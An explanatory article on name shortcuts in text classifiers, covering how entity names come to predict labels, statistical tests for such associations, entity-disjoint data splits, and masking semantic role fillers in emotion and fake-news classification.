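# Name shortcuts in text classifiers: finding them by masking the people and things a text mentions

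## Background: how a name comes to predict a label

Text classification is the task of assigning a text to one of a fixed set of categories. Spam filters do this with e-mails, and other systems sort product reviews into positive and negative, news items into real and fake, or headlines by the emotion they express. Most modern systems learn their rules from examples that people have already labelled with the right category. If a politician's name appears mostly in angry headlines in these examples, a classifier can learn to answer "anger" whenever the name occurs, whatever the headline reports. A name shortcut is a pattern of this kind, in which the identity of a particular person, organisation, place or thing predicts the category.

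### Training, testing and the score

A text's label is the category attached to it. A classifier is a function that takes a text and gives each possible label a probability. The loss measures how bad these probabilities are, and is usually minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the correct label. It is close to zero when that probability is close to 1, and grows large as the probability approaches 0. Training changes the classifier's many adjustable numbers step by step to reduce the average loss over the examples.

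A large classifier can reach a low loss on its training examples by memorising them, so researchers hold out part of the data as a test set and score the classifier on that. They commonly split the data at random. In *Experiencers, Stimuli, or Targets*, a study of emotion classification, Oberländer, Reich and Klinger (2020) used 80 per cent of each dataset for training, 10 per cent for choices made during development, and 10 per cent for the test.

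Their score was macro F1. For a single label, precision (P) is the share of the classifier's uses of the label that are correct, and recall (R) is the share of the texts with that label that the classifier finds. F1 is their harmonic mean, 2PR / (P + R), which is low if either is low. Macro F1 is the plain average of F1 over all labels, so a rare label counts as much as a common one. It can differ greatly from simple accuracy. Zhu, Sheng and colleagues (2022), in *Generalizing to the Future*, tested fake-news detectors on 2,957 real and 754 fake items from the Chinese platform Weibo. One detector, built on the pretrained language model BERT, got 85 per cent of them right, but its F1 was 0.90 for real news and only 0.62 for fake, so its macro F1 was 0.76. A program that always answered "real" would be right for 80 per cent of these items but have a macro F1 of 0.44.

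### Who feels what, and why

Emotion classification is useful for studying names because researchers have marked up several collections of texts to show what part each phrase plays in the emotion. In the sentence "Priya is furious with the airline because it lost her luggage", which has the label anger, Priya is the experiencer, the person who feels the emotion. "Furious" is the cue, the word that expresses it. The airline is the target, the thing the anger is directed at, and "it lost her luggage" is the stimulus, the event that caused the anger. Each of these parts is a semantic role, and the words that fill it are its role filler.

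Klinger (2023), in *Where are We in Event-centric Emotion Analysis?*, distinguishes the target of an emotion from its stimulus by pointing out that one can be angry at a friend but cannot be sad at somebody. The presence of a target may therefore narrow down the emotion, even without knowing who the target is.

A role filler need not be a name. *GoodNewsEveryone* (Bostan, Kim and Klinger, 2020), a collection of 5,000 English news headlines, gives the example of a couple who infuriated officials by landing their helicopter in a nature reserve, where the experiencers are "officials", an unnamed group. A name shortcut is also not tied to any single role, because the same person can be the experiencer in one headline and the target in another. The data may contain somebody who is always happy, or somebody whom everyone resents.

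### Why ordinary training picks up shortcuts

A shortcut is a pattern that predicts the label in the data at hand but is not the evidence the task is about. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) brought together cases from many parts of machine learning. In one of them, a classifier detected pneumonia on X-ray scans from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance by a metal token on the scan, and based its predictions largely on that hospital's pneumonia rate. A name can be a shortcut in the same way, when the classifier recognises whom a text mentions and relies on how often each label went with that person in training.

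An ordinary test set cannot reveal that a classifier relies on names. Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons, with the stars always in the top right or bottom left corner and the moons in the other two. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but no better than guessing once position no longer predicted shape. A rule about position and a rule about shape get the same score as long as the test pictures follow the training arrangement. A random split of headlines has the same weakness, because if a senator's headlines are mostly angry in the whole collection, they will tend to be mostly angry in both the training and test sets.

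The counts that Zhu and colleagues give for one name let us calculate how the shortcut affects a classifier's loss. Of the 29 Weibo items from 2010 to 2017 that mention Donald Trump, 28 were real. Suppose that a classifier learns nothing from the rest of the text. If it gives "real" a probability of 75 per cent, the share of real items in the whole training set, its average loss on the 29 items is 0.33. If it learns to give "real" a probability of 28/29 whenever the name occurs, the loss falls to 0.15, so training favours this rule. In 2018, however, only 33 per cent of 144 items with the name were real. On those items, the rule's average loss is about 2.3, against 1.0 for the 75 per cent probability.

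In logistic regression, the simplest classifier of this type, the mechanism is visible in one line. Each word has a weight, and a training step changes the weight of a name in proportion to

sum of (y − p) over all training texts that contain the name,

where y is 1 for a real item and 0 for a fake one, and p is the probability of "real" that the classifier currently gives. The weight comes to rest when the predictions for these texts match, on average, the share of real ones among them. Nothing in the sum depends on whether the name is evidence. But if the other words already lead to the right answer, every difference is close to zero and the name has little to add. Larger networks have no separate weight for each word, though they lower the same kind of loss.

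Names should therefore matter most where the proper evidence is weak, and an experiment with artificial markers supports this. In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026) gave some Amazon book reviews a wrong label, to make the text a poorer guide, and then inserted words that went with the label. They tested an ordinarily trained classifier on reviews in which these markers pointed the wrong way. Its accuracy was already poor, at 41 per cent, with no wrong labels, and was 6 per cent with a quarter of the labels wrong. They trained only the last layer of the network, so the figures may not carry over to classifiers trained throughout. But emotion labels are noisy too. The first three people to label the helicopter headline, for example, chose anger, anger and disgust.

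### Three ways for a name and a label to go together

Some shortcuts reflect patterns in the world, while others exist only in the dataset. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) illustrates this with a classifier meant to distinguish waterbirds from landbirds by their features. Waterbirds appear more often in front of water in the world as well as in pictures. A photographer's signature that appears on all the waterbird pictures and no others is a dataset artifact, a regularity that comes from how people collected or labelled the data. A name can be either kind of shortcut, since a politician may attract anger everywhere and for years, or only in the months when the headlines were collected, which for GoodNewsEveryone were March to October 2019.

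Causal diagrams, in which an arrow means "brings about", help show where the association comes from. Grunenwald and colleagues distinguish three structures, building on *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021).

One possibility is a common cause. A corruption scandal puts a minister's name into the headlines and also makes those headlines angry:

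minister's name ← scandal → anger

The name does not cause the anger. When the scandal is over and the minister opens a bridge, the headline is cheerful, but a classifier that has learned the name still predicts "anger". Fake-news datasets contain similar associations. In *Mitigation of Diachronic Bias in Fake News Detection Dataset*, Murayama, Wakamiya and Aramaki (2021) found that among posts about COVID-19, all those containing "bill gates" and 98 per cent of those containing "donald trump" were fake. Among claims from 2007 to 2015, 69 per cent of those containing Barack Obama's name were fake. The rumours of a period plausibly determine both whom a post mentions and whether it is true.

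The association can also come from the choice of texts:

celebrity's name → place in the dataset ← strong emotion

Suppose someone collects only headlines that name a celebrity or express a strong emotion, and that the two are unrelated in the press at large. Every calm headline in the collection must then name a celebrity, so celebrity names come to predict calm. Veitch and colleagues give a similar example with film reviews. If a dataset includes only films with at least 100 reviews, and most romantic comedies get that many but only excellent horror films do, genre will predict the score.

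Bostan and colleagues selected some headlines at random and others for their many emotion words, their named entities, or their impact on social media. Annoyance made up 22 per cent of the emotion labels among headlines chosen for named entities and under 5 per cent among those chosen at random. This comparison concerns the presence of names, not any particular name, and headlines with names may express annoyance more often in any collection. Still, it shows how much the mix of labels can depend on how texts are selected.

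In the last structure the label comes first and produces the feature:

anger → politician's name

In some datasets, the label exists before the text, so it can influence which names the text mentions. According to Bostan and colleagues, researchers built the ISEAR dataset by giving people an emotion and asking for a situation that went with it. If the people asked to write about anger kept thinking of the same politician, the label would have led them to mention that name.

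We cannot tell these structures apart from a table of names and labels alone. Murayama and colleagues' figures, for example, might reflect fact-checkers' choices about which claims to check as much as the rumours circulating at the time. The structure still matters because it determines how the predictions of a classifier unaffected by names should behave. Veitch and colleagues prove that where the label causes the text, a classifier whose predictions do not change with an irrelevant feature must give predictions independent of that feature among texts with the same label. Where the text causes the label and a common cause links the label and the feature, the predictions must be independent of the feature across all texts. These two conditions are generally incompatible, so enforcing the wrong one may discard useful evidence or leave the shortcut in place.

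In the strict sense, a confounder is a common cause of a feature and the label. Only the common-cause structure contains one, and it is the scandal; the minister's name is a trace of it. In the selection structure nothing causes both name and label, and in the last structure the name is an effect of the label. For a name to be a confounder itself, the person would have to influence both the other words of the text and the label. Zhu and colleagues assume this in their diagram, which has arrows from the entities to the news content and to its truth. But in their data the share of news mentioning Donald Trump that is real falls from 97 to 33 per cent, which makes a direct influence on truth hard to believe and looks more like a trace of changing events. Oberländer and colleagues use the word more loosely. They call a role a confounder if the classifier scores higher when it cannot read the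 role's words, regardless of what caused what.

### When the name is evidence

However, using a name is not always a mistake. Investors may welcome news that a firm is cutting 2,000 jobs if the firm has been overstaffed for years, but be alarmed if it promised last month to expand. A reader who knows which firm it is judges the news better. But whether a headline about a politician expresses anger should depend on what the headline reports, and the answer should stay the same if another politician's name is used instead.

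Data alone cannot determine whether a dependence is spurious. Veitch and colleagues treat this as a judgement that each analyst has to make for the intended use. In the bird example in *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, the roles reverse if the task is to classify birds by habitat, because the background is then needed and the plumage is the distraction. Even a perfect correlation can be spurious. If one experiencer is happy in every headline of a collection, the name predicts joy without error there, but that is no reason to read joy into a headline about that person's bankruptcy.

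The people who labelled GoodNewsEveryone had to say which emotion was dominant in each headline, and some of them may have found more anger in headlines about politicians they disliked. If so, the name is one of the causes of the recorded label, and a classifier that uses it will match the labels better but identify the dominant emotion less accurately.

We therefore need to state which evidence a classifier should use before we can test whether it uses something else. For headlines, we might say that the cue and the stimulus decide the emotion, the kind of target may narrow it down, and the identity of the people involved is irrelevant. Without such a statement, a lower score after the names are hidden could mean that the classifier has lost either a shortcut or evidence it was supposed to use.

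## Checking the data first: do names predict labels, and do they recur in the test set?

A name shortcut raises a test score only if the name is associated with a label in the training texts and also appears with that label in the test texts. Counting is enough to check both conditions, so it makes sense to do this before masking anything or even training a classifier.

### Counting names against labels

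The first step is to find the entities in each text. Zhu and colleagues used TexSmart, a public recognition tool, on their Weibo items. The next step is to merge different names for the same entity. Otherwise "United States Marine Corps", "USMC" and "Marines" are counted separately, and each count may be too small to show a pattern.

In *IRC-Bench*, Aperstein, Moran and Apartsin (2026) linked 12,337 entities from oral-history interviews this way. They had a language model extract each entity and give the title of its Wikipedia article, then used the title to look up an identifier and aliases in Wikidata, a public database. Only 51 per cent of the entities had any alias there, so the method will miss many nicknames. It also doesn't handle phrases such as "the senior senator from Ohio". Murayama and colleagues instead list the pairs of adjacent words associated with each label. This is quicker,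 but a count for "barack obama" leaves out every item that mentions him only as "Obama".

Suppose that 200 of 1,000 headlines have the label anger. One senator is the experiencer in 40 of the headlines, and 30 of these are angry:

| | Anger | Not anger | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senator is the experiencer | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| All other headlines | 170 | 790 | 960 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

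The odds of anger are the number of angry headlines divided by the number of others. They are 30/10 = 3 for the senator and 170/790 = 0.22 for everyone else. The odds ratio divides one by the other:

(30 × 790) / (10 × 170) ≈ 13.9

It would be 1 if the name and the label were unrelated. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026), a system that searches for shortcuts automatically, also computes how often the label is right when the feature is present (here 75 per cent) and what share of the label's texts contain the feature (here 30 of 200, or 15 per cent). The senator's name is therefore a strong predictor of anger, but it appears in only a small share of the texts labelled as anger.

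If the dataset marks semantic roles, each role needs its own table of name and label counts. The same senator may be the experiencer in angry headlines and the target in disgusted ones, and a single table would combine the two.

### Ruling out chance

An odds ratio doesn't reflect how much data it is based on. A person who appears in three headlines, all labeled angry, has an infinite odds ratio for anger because the formula divides by zero.

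Fisher's exact test deals with this by keeping the row and column totals fixed and treating the senator's 40 headlines as a random draw from the 1,000. The probability that exactly *a* of them are angry is then

C(200, a) × C(800, 40 − a) / C(1000, 40),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things out of n. We would expect about 8 angry headlines. Adding up the probabilities for 30 or more gives a p-value of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁴, so chance is not a serious explanation. For the person with three angry headlines, the p-value is 0.008.

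*Competency Problems* (Gardner, Merrill and colleagues, 2021) uses a simpler test. It measures how far a word's label share is from the overall share, in units of the spread expected by chance. This works well for common words, but for a name that appears in three headlines, all of them angry, it gives a p-value of about 0.0003, which is roughly thirty times too small. *CKBP v2* (2023) applies the same test to a collection of commonsense knowledge and leaves out words that occur fewer than 20 times. Many names in a news collection are rarer than that, which is a good reason to prefer the exact test.

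Even a correct p-value of 0.008 means little when there are many names. If 500 people each appear in three headlines and none has any real connection with anger, about four of them will have only angry headlines. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, so 0.05 becomes 0.0001 for 500 names and one label. The senator's p-value is well below this new threshold, but the 0.008 for the person with three headlines is above it. With several emotions, each pair of name and emotion counts as a test. *Competency Problems* corrected for 28,000 words in SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, and still found that very many of them leaned towards one label. In CKBP v2, 83 of 3,852 words leaned towards one label.

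Ravuru and Srivastava use the less strict Benjamini-Hochberg correction. It sorts the p-values of all m tests from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is no larger than its rank times 0.05/m, and accepts the associations up to and including that one. It aims to keep false alarms to 5 per cent of the accepted associations, whereas Bonferroni limits the chance of even one false alarm. Benjamini-Hochberg is usually the better choice for a first search, since a false alarm only means checking a name again.

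That second check should use different texts. Ravuru and Srivastava divide their data into two parts with the same mix of labels, search for associations in one, and keep only those that are also significant and large enough in the other. This removes associations that the search found by chance. It cannot show that the remaining ones hold outside the collection, because both parts come from the same collection.

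A name that fails the test can still mislead a classifier. Zhu and colleagues' training period contains only eight items about the footballer Lionel Messi, all real. Since 75 per cent of all items were real, eight out of eight would happen by chance about one time in ten. For Donald Trump, with 28 real items out of 29, the p-value is about 0.0025, which is significant for a single test but not after a Bonferroni correction for 100 names. Yet in 2018, 89 per cent of 95 items about Messi were fake, and the association for Trump also reversed. The test is better suited to deciding which names to examine first than to ruling names out.

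A classifier may not use a name even if the name is significantly associated with a label. In a dataset of sentence pairs, Ravuru and Srivastava found a word pattern with an odds ratio of 10 that had no reliable effect on either of the two classifiers they trained. The counts only identify possible shortcuts, so the classifier itself has to be tested to see whether it uses them.

### What the senator does to the score

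A program that always answers "not anger" is right for 800 of the 1,000 headlines. If it instead answers "anger" whenever the senator is the experiencer, it gets 30 of those 40 headlines right rather than 10, which raises the total to 820 and accuracy by 2 points. Macro F1 rises more, from 0.44 to 0.57, but mainly because the first program never answers "anger". A classifier that already recognises angry words would gain less from the shortcut.

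A new set of 1,000 headlines might again include 200 angry ones, but with the senator as the experiencer in 40 headlines, of which only 8 are angry. That is 20 per cent, the same as in the rest of the data, so the odds ratio is 1. On the senator's headlines, the rule is right only 20 per cent of the time, while always predicting "not anger" would be right 80 per cent. Yet overall accuracy falls only from 82.0 to 77.6 per cent, which one could easily attribute to harder headlines.

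Researchers therefore need to report scores on the texts that contain the entity as well as on the whole test set, and it helps to separate these texts by their correct label. In the original data, the rule labels all 10 of the senator's calm headlines angry, but none of the 790 other calm ones. Ravuru and Srivastava screen classifiers in a similar way, by checking whether a classifier wrongly chooses the label associated with a feature more often when that feature is present.

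Small numbers are the main obstacle. A test set of 100 of the 1,000 headlines would include about four that mention the senator. One remedy is cross-validation. Researchers split the data into, say, five parts and test on each part after training on the other four, so every headline is tested once. Even then, 8 correct answers out of 40 are compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from about 10 to 35 per cent. For rarer names, the only practical option is to pool all those that appear disproportionately often with the same label.

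### Keeping each entity on one side of the split

A random split with 80 per cent for training puts about 32 of the senator's headlines in the training set and 8 in the test set, and about 6 of those 8 are angry. Repeating the split with other seeds does not expose the shortcut, because the senator's headlines are still mostly angry in each new test set.

An entity-disjoint split assigns whole entities, rather than single texts, to training or test. If all 40 headlines go into training, the senator never appears in the test set. If they all go into the test set, the classifier has had no chance to learn the rule. Either way, recognising the senator can't raise the score, so the difference between the random-split and entity-disjoint scores roughly measures how much the classifier gained from seeing the same entities again. It does not measure the harm that a changed association can do, which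 requires test data containing familiar names with a different mix of labels, as in Zhu and colleagues' items from 2018.

Keeping the entities in the training and test sets separate is easy when each text belongs to one entity. *Debiasing Without Protected Attributes* (2026) keeps all of a user's posts in the same part of the data, which works because every post has one author. It is harder when a text mentions several entities. If a headline mentions a senator and a president, all the headlines about either must go on the same side of the split, and so must those about anyone else they mention, until most of the collection may have to stay on one side. Researchers can drop the headlines that connect the two sides, or split by the entity in a single role, such as the experiencer, though names in other roles can then recur. IRC-Bench has 8,635 entities in its training set and 2,468 in its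 test set, with none in both, but this covers only the entity that each text is about. A text about the department store chain Montgomery Ward also mentions Redwood City, which may well occur in training texts.

Merging aliases also matters when splitting data by identifier, because the same item can appear under different identifiers in the training and test sets. *Beyond Solver Verdicts* (2026), a study of automatic translation of problems into formal language, found that its training data and 950-item test set shared no problem identifiers, but 298 of the test items (31 per cent) had exactly the same problem text as a training item.

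### An audit of hallucination detectors

Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *When the Wrong Key Wins*, compared detectors that estimate whether a language model's answer is correct. They report AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen correct answer a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. If three correct answers have scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 and two wrong ones have 0.6 and 0.2, five of the six possible pairs are in the right order, so AUROC is 0.83. Unlike accuracy, AUROC does not depend on the score cutoff for classifying an answer as correct.

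The questions in their main dataset, ScientistQA, ask which of two scientists fits a description, and several can be about the same person. One detector, a small neural network, took the language model's internal activations as input. On questions whose facts the language model was known to have learned, the detector had an AUROC of 0.904 when the questions were split at random, but 0.765 when all questions about a person were kept on the same side of the split. A plausible reason is that the activations contain information about whom the question is about. If the language model usually gets questions about one chemist wrong, the detector can learn to score any answer about that chemist as likely to be wrong.

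The evaluation procedure changed along with the split. The random-split score comes from separate held-out test sets, and the grouped score from five-fold cross-validation, which may lower AUROC slightly if it ranks the scores of five separately trained detectors together. Tong and colleagues' own detector removes influential words from the question and measures how the model's preference between two answers shifts. Its score fell only from 0.917 to 0.908 after a similar change. The different procedure is therefore unlikely to explain most of the activation-based detector's drop of 0.139, although the two detectors might not react to it equally. Tong and colleagues also give the activation-based detector's grouped score as 0.730 elsewhere, which would make the drop larger.

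The two detectors perform almost equally well on the random split, but their scores differ by 0.14 when the split is grouped by person. Anyone choosing between them based on the random split would have had little idea how much the choice mattered.

### Repeated purchases and held-out suppliers

Gupta (2026), in *Spend Classification Without Leakage*, found similar effects when assigning standard commodity codes to the lines of organisations' purchase records. The data were 1.26 million short texts, such as "DURACELL 2032 LITHIUM BATT 9CT", from the states of California and Washington. Organisations buy the same things repeatedly, so after a random split, about 61 per cent of the test lines in each state had a text that also appeared in training. On the California data, a simple word-based classifier assigned the right code to 56.0 per cent of the texts that had appeared in training and 31.9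 per cent of the new ones.

Gupta then compared the random split with three others. One kept identical texts in the same set, one put earlier purchases in the training set and later ones in the test set, and one held out entire suppliers for testing. The table gives the percentage accuracy of three methods: always choosing the most frequent code, copying the code of the most similar training line, and fine-tuning DistilBERT, a small pretrained language model.

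| | Random | By text | By time | By supplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, most frequent code | 3.7 | 4.1 | 5.2 | 0.1 |
| California, most similar line | 43.0 | 34.5 | 35.2 | 28.8 |
| California, DistilBERT | 43.8 | 40.4 | 40.4 | 32.6 |
| Washington, most frequent code | 4.1 | 4.6 | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| Washington, most similar line | 87.5 | 79.5 | 81.3 | 83.5 |
| Washington, DistilBERT | 87.1 | 83.0 | 84.9 | 85.8 |

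Only the supplier split is entity-disjoint, and on its own it is a poor test for name shortcuts. The classifiers saw the item text but not the supplier field, so they could learn mostly about a supplier's products and its way of describing them. More than 40 per cent of the test lines still repeated a training text, because different suppliers sell the same goods. On the California data, accuracy also fell for a reason unrelated to memorisation. The most frequent code in training was right for 3.7 per cent of lines under the random split but only 0.1 per cent under the supplier split, so the held-out suppliers evidently sold different things. A baseline that ignores the text is an easy way to detect such a change, and any entity-disjoint result should include one.

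A random split of the Washington data hides DistilBERT's advantage over copying the most similar line. The two appear equally good under that split, but copying is 2.3 to 3.6 points worse under each of the others. Gupta founded a company that sells spend-classification software, and he ran each configuration only once, but others can repeat these comparisons because the data and code are public.

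The loss from a stricter split varies a great deal between tasks and classifiers. In *Beyond Solver Verdicts*, removing test items whose problem text also appeared in training lowered AUROC only from 0.961 to 0.955. *A Leakage-Aware Comparative Benchmark of Machine Learning, Deep Learning, and Transformer Models* (2026), on detecting leukaemia in medical images, reports a loss of about 0.04 for two classifiers when no patient had images in both the training and test sets. No standard correction exists for a published score, and finding many repeats in a test set does not prove that they inflated the score, so measuring any inflation requires running the stricter test.

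### What the split leaves in place

An entity-disjoint split controls only what a classifier learns from the training set. A pretrained language model may have processed thousands of articles about the senator before anyone collected the headlines. The texts in IRC-Bench describe an entity without naming it, and GPT-4o gave the exact name for 27 per cent of the test texts without training on the collection. Llama 3.1 8B, a smaller model, improved from 14 to 39 per cent after training on texts whose answers were all other entities, so its knowledge of the test entities must have come largely from pretraining. An emotion classifier built on such a model may likewise associate the senator with anger even if no training headline is about the senator.

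## Masking role fillers step by step

Counts and entity-disjoint splits show whether a name shortcut is available to a classifier. To measure how much a role's words contribute to the classifier's predictions, researchers mask those words and see how the score changes. Oberländer and colleagues illustrate this with the sentence "John hates cars because they pollute the environment". John is the experiencer, "hates" is the cue, "cars" is the target, and "they pollute the environment" is the stimulus.

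### The four settings

Each hidden word becomes an X. In the last row of the table, "exp-begin" and "exp-end" stand for special symbols that mark the experiencer.

| Setting | Role | What the classifier reads |
|---|---|---|
| As-Is | none | John hates cars because they pollute the environment |
| Without | experiencer | X hates cars because they pollute the environment |
| Without | cue | John X cars because they pollute the environment |
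| Without | target | John hates X because they pollute the environment |
| Without | stimulus | John hates cars because X X X X |
| Only | experiencer | John X X X X X X X |
| Only | cue | X hates X X X X X X |
| Only | target | X X cars X X X X X |
| Only | stimulus | X X X X they pollute the environment |
| Position | experiencer | exp-begin John exp-end hates cars because they pollute the environment |

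The difference between the As-Is and Without scores shows how much the classifier's performance falls or rises when the role's words are hidden. The Only score shows how well it does with just those words. These results can differ when roles carry similar information. For example, "hates" and "pollute" both suggest a negative emotion, so hiding either may barely lower the score, even though each would be a good predictor alone. The Only setting for the experiencer is especially informative about name shortcuts, because a classifier given "John" and seven placeholders has little besides the name to use.

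Position masks no words but shows the classifier which ones fill the role, so a higher score than As-Is suggests that the classifier had trouble identifying them from the plain text. It also reveals that the text has such a role, which may itself be a clue to the emotion.

The X in the Without setting reveals the same things. This setting therefore both removes words from the As-Is text and marks where they were. Comparing Without with Position helps separate these two changes, because both settings mark the role but only Without removes the words.

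An earlier experiment with such markers shows that the measured effect of hiding names can depend heavily on the comparison. Kim and Klinger (2019), in *Frowning Frodo, Wincing Leia, and a Seriously Great Friendship*, trained a neural network to predict which of eight emotions connects two characters in a short story. They used 20 stories, nearly all of them fan fiction, and held out each story in turn. On development data, F1 was 31 per cent for plain text, 19 per cent with markers around the characters' names, and 30 per cent with the markers but without the names. Hiding the names therefore raised F1 by 11 points compared with the marked text, but left it one point below the plain text. Since the network scored 31 per cent with visible names and no markers, names alone cannot explain the 19 per cent score.

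When the network also had to predict who felt the emotion, the three scores were 26, 33 and 38 per cent. Kim and Klinger point out that the markers revealed part of the answer in this task, because one kind of marker stood for the experiencer and another for the character who caused the emotion.

### Choosing what to hide and what to put in its place

Before masking, a person or a program has to find the words to hide. People can recognise an unnamed experiencer, but they often disagree. For the stories in Kim and Klinger's study, pairs of annotators reached an F1 of only 27 to 33 per cent on which characters had an emotional relationship at a given point, even when they did not have to agree on the emotion.

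Automatic detection takes less work and can be used on new texts, but it misses some mentions. If a program has a 90 per cent chance of finding each mention of a name, independently of the others, it has only a 73 per cent chance (0.9³) of finding all three mentions in a text. In the other 27 per cent of cases, the name is still visible to the classifier, so the test will underestimate its effect. Researchers should check a sample of masked texts by hand.

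The next choice is between one placeholder per word and one per span. If four X's replace "they pollute the environment", the classifier can still infer how long the stimulus was. A single X hides that but shortens the text, so Without and As-Is texts differ in length. *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* (Madsen, Meade and colleagues, 2021) uses one placeholder per token (a word or piece of a word) to keep the length constant.

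The pattern of placeholders can even be enough to predict the label. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, give the example of a classifier that has to tell whether an object is on the left or the right of a picture. If researchers cover the object and then train a new classifier, it can read the answer off the position of the cover. They express the problem in terms of mutual information, I(A; B), which measures how much knowing A reduces the uncertainty about B. Let C be the label, M the pattern of hidden words, and x′ the masked text. Then

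I(x′; C) = I(x′; C | M) + I(M; C) − I(M; C | x′).

The first term on the right is the information the visible words add once the pattern is known, and the second is the information in the pattern itself. With a reserved placeholder, the pattern can be read directly from the masked text, so the last term is zero and does not offset the second. Suppose a collection has only two equally common emotions, every stimulus for anger is a four-word clause, and every stimulus for joy is a single noun. The placeholders then determine the emotion completely, even though they hide every word of the stimulus. To check for this, one can train a classifier on the pattern alone, with an O for each visible word and an X for each hidden one. If it does better than always guessing the same emotion, part of the masked score comes from the masking itself.

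A plain placeholder hides the kind of entity as well as its identity, so "X resigns" could be about a person or an entire board. A typed placeholder such as [person] keeps the kind of entity, which makes it better for isolating identity. A substitute name makes the text look natural, but the new name may have its own associations, so researchers should draw it at random from a large pool, independently of the label. Even then, some information about the original remains in the grammar. "X hate cars" has a plural experiencer, and "X lost her luggage" probably has a female one. The letter X is also a poor placeholder for recent news, where it could mean the social network.

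Pronouns and repeated mentions can also reveal a masked entity. When Oberländer and colleagues mask the target in the example, "cars" disappears but "they pollute the environment" stays, and a reader can easily guess that "they" are vehicles or factories. If a senator is the experiencer of a headline and the stimulus mentions her again by name, masking the experiencer leaves her name visible. A test of the role should hide the words that fill it, but a test for name shortcuts should hide every mention of the entity in any role, including nicknames and descriptions that identify one person. Numbered placeholders such as [person 1] and [person 2] show which mentions refer to the same person without giving any names.

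Some role fillers contain no name. Wegge, Troiano and colleagues give the example "I felt guilty when he cried" in *Experiencer-Specific Emotion and Appraisal Prediction*, with two experiencers whose emotions may differ. Masking "I" and "he" removes the difference between the writer and somebody else, but it hides no particular person, so a name shortcut cannot explain a change in the score. Researchers should therefore report the score separately for names, pronouns and common nouns such as "officials".

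### Masking before training or only at the test

A researcher can mask the role in both the training and test texts and train a new classifier, or mask it only in the test texts and run an existing classifier on them. The first procedure, which Oberländer and colleagues follow, measures how well a classifier can do using only the rest of the text. The second measures how much the existing classifier depends on the role, which matters more to someone about to use that classifier.

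Masking the inputs to an existing classifier can give very different results from retraining on masked inputs. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, trained an image classifier that was right for 76.68 per cent of the pictures in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. When they replaced a random 90 per cent of the pixels with a constant colour, its accuracy fell to 0.5 per cent, but new classifiers trained on such pictures reached 63.53 per cent on average over five runs. Only 13 of the 76 points lost were still missing after retraining; the existing classifier had lost the other 63 because the altered pictures were unlike any it had been trained on.

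Their method, ROAR (RemOve And Retrain), therefore retrains after each removal. Hooker and colleagues also compare results with and without retraining on artificial data with 16 features, of which only four depend on the label. When they removed the other 12 first, a retrained linear classifier lost no accuracy, while one trained on all 16 features and not retrained got worse quickly. They take this to mean that skipping retraining gives misleading results. But all 16 features share a common source of noise, and a linear classifier can use the 12 uninformative ones to subtract it from the other four. The drop in accuracy without retraining therefore correctly shows that the existing classifier depended on the 12 features, but it would be wrong to conclude that those features reveal anything about the label by themselves.

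Retraining can instead hide a classifier's reliance on a name. Suppose an emotion classifier relies heavily on a senator's name. If researchers mask the name and retrain, the new classifier may learn to rely on "the White House" or a party's name and score just as well. Researchers can then conclude that the data contain a substitute for the senator's name, but not that the first classifier ignored it.

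### What a trained classifier does with a placeholder

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, disagree with part of Hooker and colleagues' argument. They say that if one particular trained classifier's prediction drops when words are replaced, the replacement certainly caused the drop. They object that the classifier had no chance to learn what the placeholder means during training, so the size of the change depends on accidents the test isn't meant to measure, such as the network's random starting values.

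They illustrate this with a classifier that judges the sentiment of single words. Hiding the word always produces the same input, a lone placeholder. Suppose the classifier gives "love" a 95 per cent probability of being positive and "hate" 5 per cent. If it gives the placeholder 90 per cent, hiding "love" changes the probability by 5 points and hiding "hate" changes it by 85. With a different random start, the placeholder might get 10 per cent, and then hiding "love" would change the probability by 85 points and hiding "hate" by 5. We can't tell from either result which word the classifier has learned more about.

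The kind of placeholder also affects accuracy. Hase and colleagues compared five ways of removing random words from the input of BERT and of RoBERTa, a related pretrained model. The best were the mask token used in the models' pretraining and a setting that stops the network from attending to the removed words. On movie-review sentences, replacing the words' internal vectors with zeros lowered BERT's accuracy by up to 10 points more than using the mask token. Deleting the words lowered RoBERTa's accuracy by up to 4.7 points more than switching off attention to them.

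As a remedy, they added a masked copy of every text to the training data, with the same label and only 5 to 50 per cent of the words left. This raised accuracy on masked texts by up to 22.9 points and nearly eliminated the differences between methods of removal, but lowered accuracy on ordinary texts by an average of 0.7 points across six datasets. It also changed how important words appeared to be. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, a random search for the most influential words found sets whose removal lowered an ordinary classifier's confidence by 55.8 points, compared with 31.6 points for a classifier trained with masked copies. Some of this difference may be a real change in how the classifier works, because training on texts with missing words encourages it to rely on several clues.

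Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, developed this into a procedure that needs only one classifier, so researchers test the same one that goes into use. In each small training batch, half the texts stay complete and the others lose a random share of their words, anywhere from none to all. On 16 datasets, RoBERTa trained this way did as well on complete texts as RoBERTa trained the ordinary way, but it needed about twice as many passes through the data.

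Masking every word shows why the extra training is needed. Only the length of the text remains, so a classifier should do at least as well as one that always chooses the most frequent label. Classifiers trained with masking reached that baseline, but ordinarily trained ones did worse. Madsen and colleagues also compared the network's internal activations on masked test texts with those on randomly masked validation texts. The activations were consistently similar only after training with masking. A classifier already in use would therefore need further training, which would make it a different classifier from the one being examined.

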